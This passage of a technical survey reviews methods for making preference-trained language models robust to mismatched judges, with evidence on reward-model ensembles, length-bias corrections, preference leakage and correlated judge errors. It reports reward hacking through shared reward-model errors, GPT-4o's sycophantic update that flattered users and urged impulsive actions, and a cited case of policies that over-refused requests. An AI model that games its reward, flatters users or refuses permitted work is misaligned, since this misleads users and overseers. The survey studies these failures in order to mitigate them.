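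Every method improved on the supervised starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs, all the methods that distilled an explicit reward model scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO. This was the harder case because the oracle tended to favour long summaries. The DPO baseline was fair because the researchers tried seven values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Adding pessimism to DPO without distillation did not outperform the distillation methods.

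The version with a family of reward models generally did best in the harder case. To build the family, Fisch and colleagues drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the pairs, and fitted a reward model to each. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up closest to a reward model from a subset that favoured long ones. The researchers suggest that this explains the method's success. A family made of checkpoints from a single reward model's training gave no gain.

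The result depends on the researchers knowing in advance that length was the problem. They varied it deliberately, which put a better approximation of the judge into the family. Varying length this way also leaves less data. If the longer summary wins only 20% of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

Fisch and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness comparisons without a deliberate bias, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, and the methods performed nearly equally well. The policy distilled from a family of reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, it won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won and lost equally often against DPO.

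### Ensembles and their shared errors

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold-standard reward model to test three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-N sampling, the lowest score and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, while the plain mean still did when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the same two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. They matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of KL penalty.

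As in other gold-standard experiments, the ensemble had to cope with limited and noisy labels but not with a different set of preferences.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy against one reward model could fail to improve its score under another reward model fitted to the same data. Ensembles of reward models helped, and they generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the policies exploited some errors that all the members shared.

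Adding members to the ensemble can't solve this, because averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.8, for a total of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total to 0.70, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.60. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help with the shared part either, because the models agree on the responses they all overrate.

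*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network several output layers, each acting as a separate reward model. This performed as well as a full ensemble while using less time and memory. But the reward models share a network, so they can't have the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. If every judge overrates all responses to a prompt by the same amount, the choice between them doesn't change, but if the judges all overrate a particular kind of response, a policy can exploit the error no matter how many judges the developer averages.

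### Changes to the reward model's training

Other proposals leave the policy's objective unchanged and alter how the reward model is trained. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises reward sums other than zero in each training batch, to discourage extreme scores.

*BaseReward* (2025) tested a closely related penalty, the average squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, on a reward model that handles images as well as text. It tried penalty weights up to 0.1 and a separate length correction, and left both the penalty and the correction out of its default training. The experiment compared reward models, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on them.

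Such a penalty would also probably do little on its own. The pairwise version doesn't limit the difference between two responses' rewards, since 10 and −10 sum to zero just as 1 and −1 do. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the KL-regularised optimum, so the penalty could help the policy only indirectly, by changing what else the reward model learns.

*reWordBench* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This model's accuracy fell less than a standard reward model's when the researchers altered the test inputs, even in ways quite unlike paraphrasing. The exception was a set of safety questions, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. When the researchers used the reward models to align a language model, a language-model judge consistently preferred the outputs obtained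 with the paraphrase-trained one. The judge did differ from the training signal, which came from human ratings, but again not in a controlled way.

### Robust DPO under shifted preferences

Jian and Yang tested TPO on short texts expressing emotions. To simulate preferences, they built two reward functions and used a weighted mixture of them to decide which response in each pair was better. They changed the preferences at test time by changing the weights. In other tests, they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the proportions of six groups of examples, or combined all the changes.

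With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, TPO ranked 85.4% of pairs correctly under shifted preferences, compared with 82.9% for DPO, 84.0% for WDPO and 82.2% for Dr. DPO. In the worst-off group, TPO's lead over DPO was larger (82.3% to 78.2%), but WDPO was within a point of TPO, at 81.5%.

Under shifted preferences, the older robust methods did worse than plain DPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where DPO scored 86.9%, WDPO 85.3% and Dr. DPO 82.9%. WDPO's advantage over DPO on Qwen therefore did not carry over to Llama. TPO had the best average accuracy in every setting on both models.

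Jian and Yang also tested the three parts of TPO separately. On the Qwen model under shifted preferences, the part that guards against changed prompts scored 85.0%, higher than the 83.3% scored by the part designed for uncertain labels. Part of the gain may therefore come from general regularisation that depends little on matching the ambiguity set to the type of shift.

All these figures measure how well a policy ranks fixed pairs of responses, and nobody judged the responses the policies generated. This is a serious limitation, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate.

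In a separate test, Jian and Yang reversed some of the training labels and kept the test labels correct. The best method depended on which labels they reversed. When they picked the labels at random, rDPO, which was designed for random errors, did best. When they reversed the labels with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO at higher ones.

They also trained larger Llama models on comparisons labelled by a reward model, then tested them on standard benchmarks. The clearest gain was on IFEval, which tests instruction following, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% with DPO and 79.6% with TPO at a label radius of 0.005. A label radius of zero gave about half of that gain, and a radius of 0.01 did no better than zero. Most scores on the other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

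### Robust Nash Alignment in games with three responses

In three experiments, Ahmed and colleagues compared Robust Nash Alignment with the baseline NashMD, an ordinary KL-regularised Nash method that treats the estimated preference model as correct.

The first experiment used 60 artificial games with three responses each. The first response beats the second with a probability between 51.5% and 54%. The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, with probabilities between 75% and 90%. With so few responses, the researchers could compute the best possible worst-case payoff and see how close each policy came to it.

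They trained robust policies at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with β = 0.05. When the test radius matched the training radius, robust training improved the worst-case payoff in all 60 games, by an average of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 respectively. The payoff is on the scale of a win probability, so these are gains of roughly two to five percentage points. The gains closed 91%, 96% and 97% of the gap between NashMD and the optimum.

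Training with too large a radius hurt performance when the actual shift was small. The policy trained at 0.4 did worse than NashMD in every game at a test radius of 0.05, and better in only a quarter of them at a test radius of 0.1. The policy trained at 0.2 also did worse than NashMD on average at a test radius of 0.05. Underestimating the shift was safer, because each robust policy beat NashMD in all 60 games at every test radius larger than its training radius. A developer who is unsure how far the judge will differ therefore has some reason to choose a smaller training radius.

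Ahmed and colleagues designed the games so that an adversary could reverse the narrow majority but not the clear ones. But by their own measure of distance, reducing a 75% preference to an even split takes only 0.144 nats. At a radius of 0.2, the adversary could do this to a clear majority in about a quarter of such games, and at 0.4 in about four-fifths. The results at the larger radii therefore reflect broad uncertainty about preferences as well as the fragility of the narrow majority.

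Training in this experiment solved the adversary's problem exactly, which is possible only when there are very few responses. The result shows that the robust objective has the intended effect, but language models need an approximate algorithm, which may not get as close to the optimum.

### Reranking for simulated annotators

In the second experiment, a small language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 prompts taken from IMDb film reviews. Scoring rules simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed analysis, short direct answers and balanced discussion respectively. The training preferences weighted the three groups equally.

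For evaluation, the researchers drew 600 other mixtures at random within a given KL distance of the equal mixture. One group's share can rise from a third to about 49% within a distance of 0.05, and to about 82% within 0.5. The researchers counted the mixtures under which the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with NashMD.

Across five training radii and five test distances, the lowest share of mixtures was 76.6%. The smallest training radius, 0.01, gave the best results, with shares from 98.6% at a test distance of 0.05 to 84.4% at 0.5. Larger radii, which make training more cautious, lowered the shares even when the group proportions had changed a great deal.

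Ahmed and colleagues call this share a win rate, but it differs from the usual win rate because a policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every mixture would score 100%. An exact tie also counts in the robust policy's favour.

The robust policy's high shares near the equal mixture may partly reflect weaker regularisation. Because its chance of beating NashMD changes linearly with the group proportions, it can win or tie under nearly 99% of the surrounding mixtures only if it also does so under the equal mixture for almost every prompt. But under the preferences NashMD was trained on, the equilibrium it is designed to find can lose on balance only to a policy that has moved further from the reference policy. Unless NashMD had stopped short of that equilibrium, the robust policy either tied with it or had moved further from the reference.

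### Outside judges for the robust summariser

The third experiment most closely resembles a developer facing an unfamiliar judge. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Reddit summaries, using preferences from PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly. PairRM's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The best-fitting scores gave probabilities that differed from PairRM's by about three percentage points on average, and 1.4% of triples formed a cycle.

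Three language models from different families, none of them used in training, then compared the robust policy's summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 prompts.

With a training radius of 0.01, the robust policy won 70.8% of comparisons under DeepSeek-R1, 57.7% under Gemma-4 and 49.2% under Nemotron-3. With a radius of 0.05, it won 62.5%, 61.5% and 73.2%, respectively. The standard error from sampling 1,000 prompts is about 1.6 points, so the 49.2% is effectively a tie and the other five win rates are well above 50%. This standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs.

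The effect of the radius also depended on the judge. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 took Nemotron-3's figure from a tie to the highest of the six, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's by eight points. A developer who could use only one judge might have picked the worse radius for another.

These are the most encouraging results so far for robustness to a different judge, but the win rates compare two KL-regularised policies, so they don't measure whether either policy improved on the model it started from. The robust method also made two changes to NashMD. It added an adversary that changes the preferences, and it replaced NashMD's opponent, a blend of the current and reference policies, with a separately trained rival. The comparison doesn't show which change helped.

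No people judged the summaries, and Ahmed and colleagues state that none of the three experiments verifies their guarantee.

The table brings the trials together, with the reason that the judge could disagree with the training signal in each.

| Method | Source of mismatch | Judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | Not controlled: human labels, model as judge | GPT-4o | Level with DPO at the standard setting, far better with a weak penalty or long training |
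| χ² occupancy penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Training reward differs from true reward | True reward | Less reward hacking than with existing methods |
| Distillation from several reward models (Fisch and colleagues) | Pairs selected by length | Model that supplied the labels | Better than DPO when short summaries won at least half the pairs |
| Cautious ensembles (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*) | Limited and noisy labels | Model that supplied the labels | Less overoptimisation, but PPO still needed a KL penalty |
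| Paraphrase training (*reWordBench*) | Not controlled: human ratings, model as judge | Language model | Better outputs than with a standard reward model |
| TPO (Jian and Yang) | New mixture of two reward functions | Simulated preferences | 85.4% accuracy on Qwen, against 82.9% for DPO |
| Robust Nash, small games (Ahmed and colleagues) | Worst preference model within a radius | Exact calculation | 91–97% of the gap closed at the matched radius |
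| Robust Nash, reranking (Ahmed and colleagues) | New mixture of three groups | Simulated preferences | At least level with NashMD under 76.6% or more of mixtures |
| Robust Nash, summaries (Ahmed and colleagues) | Judges from other model families | Three language models | Five win rates of 57.7–73.2% over NashMD, one of 49.2% |

### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer who knows how the judges differ might penalise the known bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO against an open reward model, with β = 0.02. They subtracted λ points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, and repeated each run four times.

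The length penalty shortened responses as intended, from an average of 204 tokens without it to 170 at λ = 8. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at about 61%. But on TriviaQA, a set of open questions with known answers, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty left both TriviaQA figures close to the original model's, so the penalty caused the change.

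Lamparth and colleagues conclude that, under the length penalty, the policy raised its reward by giving more confident answers instead of longer ones. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, even when they are correct, and a length penalty lowers those scores further because hedges add words. A judge who cares about accuracy would then prefer the policy trained without the penalty.

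The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that the harm came from the reward model scoring confident answers higher. The researchers did not test that explanation directly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by about 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The size of the harm is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy at λ = 8. The small drop in accuracy at λ = 4 could be noise.

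The covariance formula for small steps explains how a penalty on one trait can change another. If length is measured in hundreds of tokens, subtracting λ times length from the reward changes the average of any other trait g by about

−λ · Cov_ref(length, g) / β.

If the reference policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative and a length penalty raises confidence. The same penalty lowers accuracy if the shorter answers tend to be less accurate.

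The outcome therefore depends on the reference policy as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example in which the reward model, the correction and the test data are fixed and only the reference policy changes. One policy leads to a clean improvement, another to an improvement with a side effect, and two others to a lower true reward. No score calculated on the fixed test data can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward of every response.

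Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. In the training runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user pushed back. In an earlier test that they cite, policies trained with a similar penalty became overcautious and refused too many requests.

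Their second experiment tested two published corrections for length bias under best-of-N selection. A one-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the highest-scoring one, with and without the corrections.

One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts, then subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval's general-purpose prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in the pooled data. But best-of-64 compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

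The two measures can diverge because prompts differ. Suppose prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high rewards, but length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Reward then rises with length in the pooled data, and subtracting that trend penalises the longer answers to each prompt. After the subtraction, three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers within a prompt to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval.

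This correction almost removed the bias from the pooled data, but its effect on quality was mixed. In comparisons adjusted for length, answers picked with it won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against answers picked without it. The result was significantly worse for two reward models, significantly better for two and unchanged for one. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while that of the others changed by at most 0.6 points.

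The other correction uses long and short answers to the same prompt to find a direction that represents length in the reward model's last hidden layer, then removes that direction. On AlpacaEval, this brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models, and the corrected picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of them. Corrected picks from the fifth, the one that had lost accuracy in mathematics, won only 46.2% of the time, even though its length bias had nearly disappeared.

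## Evaluation studies: whether the second judge is an independent test

Most trials of the proposed objectives used a language model as the evaluation judge. A good score from such a judge is evidence of robustness only if it would have detected the training preference model's mistakes. Two language models often have similar training data and preferences, so they may well make the same mistakes.

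### Preference leakage

Developers often use a strong language model to write or label training data for a smaller "student" model, then grade the student with the same model or a close relative. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that this can inflate the student's score. The student picks up its teacher's style, format and wording, and the judge rewards them, an effect the paper calls preference leakage.

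To measure preference leakage, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a copy of a student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with both students' teachers as judges. If a is a student's win rate under its own teacher and b is its win rate under the other student's teacher, the preference leakage score is the average of (a − b)/(a + b) over the two students. For example, the score is 20% if each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins.

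With two student models and three pairs of teachers, the scores ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%. The four scores for pairs that included Gemini were all above 16%, while the two for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero. A score near zero doesn't mean that the judges are unbiased, because two judges with the same bias would also agree about both students.

The team then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, with Mistral 7B as the student.

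| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Developers who check independence by comparing model names could miss the link in the second row. The generator was a fine-tuned Mistral model, yet the leakage was almost as large as when one model was both generator and judge. Few developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to trace such a link.

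These students learned by imitating whole answers. When the teachers only chose between pairs of responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is much closer to preference optimisation, and the result is fairly reassuring, although it comes from a single pair of teachers.

Style explains part of the leakage, since the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style. Values can also pass from teacher to student. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students moved towards their teachers' value preferences even when the training data contained only ordinary tasks, with no questions about opinions.

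### One model as teacher, judge and opponent

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the overlap is complete. The paper tests Direct Nash Optimization, which approximates a Nash policy through repeated rounds of DPO. In each of three rounds, the current policy writes five responses to every prompt. A teacher model scores these and a response of its own from 0 to 6, and the policy trains on pairs with clearly different scores. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference policy, so no penalty directly keeps the final policy close to the original model.

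In the main runs, GPT-4o was the teacher, the evaluation judge and one of two opponents. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the 41.4% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Tsai and colleagues warn that part of this gain may come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to responses that resemble its own, rather than from better responses. They cite the 24% leakage score for a shared model, but say it comes from other settings and can't be used as a correction. They also decline to rank the 8B and 70B models on this result.

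Neither of their variations settles the matter. Against the other opponent, an older version of GPT-4, the win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, but GPT-4o was still the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the gain against GPT-4o shrank from 13.6 to 8.4 points. The gain may have shrunk because GPT-4o rates responses more accurately, or because it favours policies it helped to train. Scoring both policies with both models, as in the leakage experiments, would have helped separate these explanations.

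Longer responses make the gains harder to interpret. Over the three rounds, the average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and the team did not check whether the length adjustment works for responses this long. They ran each configuration once and used no human judges. The additions they consider most important are a judge from outside the GPT family, an independent benchmark, a comparison at matched length and a check for lost capabilities.

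### Disagreement between model judges and people

How often a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six annotators whether responses broke specific written rules. The model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

Agreement is much lower for open-ended preferences. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. Three open-weight judges matched the experts' majority on 43–47% of pairs and the crowdworkers' majority on 47–54%, counting a tie as a possible verdict. Even when the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Studies that report a judge's agreement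 with people should therefore specify which group they used.

Some of this disagreement is not caused by errors in the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and people disagree mostly about texts on which people also disagree with one another. Such texts may have no correct verdict.

Judges also disagree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. In Jha's tests, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24–45% of pairs. When only the required output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured preferences for flattery, jargon and list formatting, which add to these problems.

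*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time. The choice of judge may therefore matter more than the noise in any one judge's verdicts.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges provide a stronger test than one only if their errors differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the difference in design to produce different errors.

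On all seven sets of graded ratings, these judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Inconsistency in the human labels may be part of the reason, since on four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single rater agreed with the other raters.

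Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much information shared errors remove. If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. They made ten judges from five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

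Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark with an error correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, but the open-weight judges were right about two-thirds of the time.

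Wrong labels could account for some of the correlation among the strongest judges, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. If 4% of labels were wrong, judges with 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.4 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of adding label noise only on the weaker judges, and found that it was small.

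Shared errors also affect which policies a judge favours. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also underestimate models more accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

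### Agreement on a fixed test set

A judge's agreement with trusted labels on a fixed set of responses can overstate its ability to choose between good responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the responses, its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt produced only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have produced over random choice.

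Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs. The overall correlation was higher partly because both sets of scores varied mainly between prompts. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

Direct comparisons helped in some tests. When GPT-5 chose between two responses, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same responses separately. However, some of the pairs were easy, and in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

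Another problem is that optimisation favours responses that the training judge overrates. Suppose the training judge is wrong about 1% of the reference policy's responses, giving these poor responses its highest scores. Best-of-N sampling then returns one of them whenever the N samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

An evaluation judge that also misjudges 1% of the reference policy's responses could make its errors independently of the training judge, or it could overrate half of the responses that the training judge overrates.

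| N | KL divergence (nats) | Selected responses that are poor | Poor and missed by the independent judge | Poor and missed by the judge with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 0.15% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63.4% | 0.6% | 31.7% |

All three judges are 99% accurate on ordinary responses. But when the training judge picks one response from 100 samples, it is wrong about nearly two-thirds of its picks, and the evaluation judge with shared errors approves half of those wrong picks. This happens because the training judge's errors are overratings. If it underrated 1% of responses instead, it would almost never pick one of them.

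Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a fixed test that could predict this kind of failure. They used 14 reward models to select among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. For each reward model, they plotted its score and a measure of true quality, such as the share of correct answers, against the square root of the KL divergence. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve.

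They then tried 16 ways of building a test set. One was modelled on a widely used benchmark and paired correct human solutions with wrong answers from a GPT-4 model that had no preference training. Scores on it explained only 1–3% of the variation in overoptimisation. The wrong answers were much longer than the human solutions, so a reward model could pass the test without checking the mathematics. Scores on a test set that compared three correct answers with three wrong ones, all from a varied group of models, explained 84–94% of the variation.

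The best of these figures is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from only 14 reward models and 16 designs. The designs that best predicted overoptimisation under best-of-N were not the best at predicting results after PPO training. The earlier *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. A well-built test set can help a developer discard weak judges, but someone still has to examine the optimised responses.

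### Evidence in published mitigation studies

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training, such as the preference for long answers. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, although for two this emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 works examined optimised responses and found an improvement, but didn't report changes across a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's true quality. These gaps leave open whether, for example, a correction for length made the policy overconfident, as happened in the survey's own training runs.

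Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to test a corrected reward model by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and to report true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend using at least two reference policies of different origins, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They also ask researchers to report any change in the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but affects the optimal policy in the same way as halving β.

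Measurements on the policies trained before and after a correction are provably enough to distinguish success from the main kinds of failure, assuming that the researcher can measure true quality and has listed every unwanted trait that might change. In practice, researchers have to use an evaluation judge's scores in place of true quality, so the judge's independence still matters.

### What a convincing test would contain

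A convincing test would use several evaluation judges whose errors are nearly unrelated to the training judge's. Researchers can check how the errors are related on a small set of trusted comparisons, which is safer than assuming that judges from different companies make different errors. Liu and colleagues' policies, for instance, scored well with GPT-4.1 by using a strategy learned against a different judge. Researchers should report a separate win rate for each judge, because an average could hide one judge under which the policy got worse.

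Some of the judges should be people, preferably from more than one group. If the true win rate is 55%, a study needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each comparison should use a different prompt, since extra votes on the same responses add less information. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote by their ten judges as independent, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 comparisons. Counting each comparison once reduced this to 52%.

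At least one judge should play no part in development. A developer who uses a judge's scores to choose β, the radius ρ or the stopping point is optimising against that judge, even if its scores never enter the training reward.

The judges should score new responses from the trained policy, and people should read a sample of them, as Liu and colleagues did.

Evaluations should compare competing objectives at the same KL divergence from the reference policy or at the same training reward, ideally at several levels. Using the same β is not enough, because objectives can differ in how strong their penalties are at that β. For example, χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β. Matching the KL divergence tests whether one objective scores higher with the second judge after moving the same distance from the reference policy. Matching the training reward tests how much of that reward carries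 over to the second judge's scores. It also suits comparisons between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, whose KL divergences are hard to compare.

Finally, each judge should compare every trained policy with the reference policy (the model before training), which the outside judges in Ahmed and colleagues' summarisation experiment did not do. Suppose a judge prefers a new method's policy to a DPO policy 60% of the time, but prefers the DPO policy to the reference policy only 35% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would prefer the new policy to the reference policy only about 45% of the time.

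## Deployed systems: training signals that later evaluation contradicted

Once a model is released, its users become an evaluation judge, and developers can consult only a small sample of them beforehand. Developers have publicly explained several cases in which a model did well on the signals used to build it and then disappointed users or the developer's own staff.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

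On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Four days later, it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

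Small changes to reward weights can have a large combined effect, even if each seems harmless alone. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. The main reward has 80% of the weight and the click reward has 20%, the reference policy flatters 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then flatters 0.2% of the time. Moving five percentage points of weight to the click reward raises this to only 0.9%, but three such changes raise it to 15%. With β = 1, the three changes would raise flattery only from 7% to 10%. The stronger penalty limits this increase, but it also leaves more flattery under the original weights, 7% instead of 0.2%.

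OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

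The user trial counted the same kind of clicks as the new reward, so it was not an independent test of that reward. If a model learns to earn approval by flattering people, its approval rate will go up. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Those signals offer little protection if none of them measures the trait that has changed. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation, although staff had discussed the risk.

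The expert testers came closest to detecting the problem, though they didn't explicitly report sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and a failure to fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this account, the two judges could be the same person, who first clicks on a pleasant reply and later decides whether the advice was good.

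OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It planned to offer users an optional early testing phase and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

This is strong evidence that a user trial can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about what caused it, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the click reward.

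### A reward for goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a less harmful habit to a particular reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit of mentioning goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

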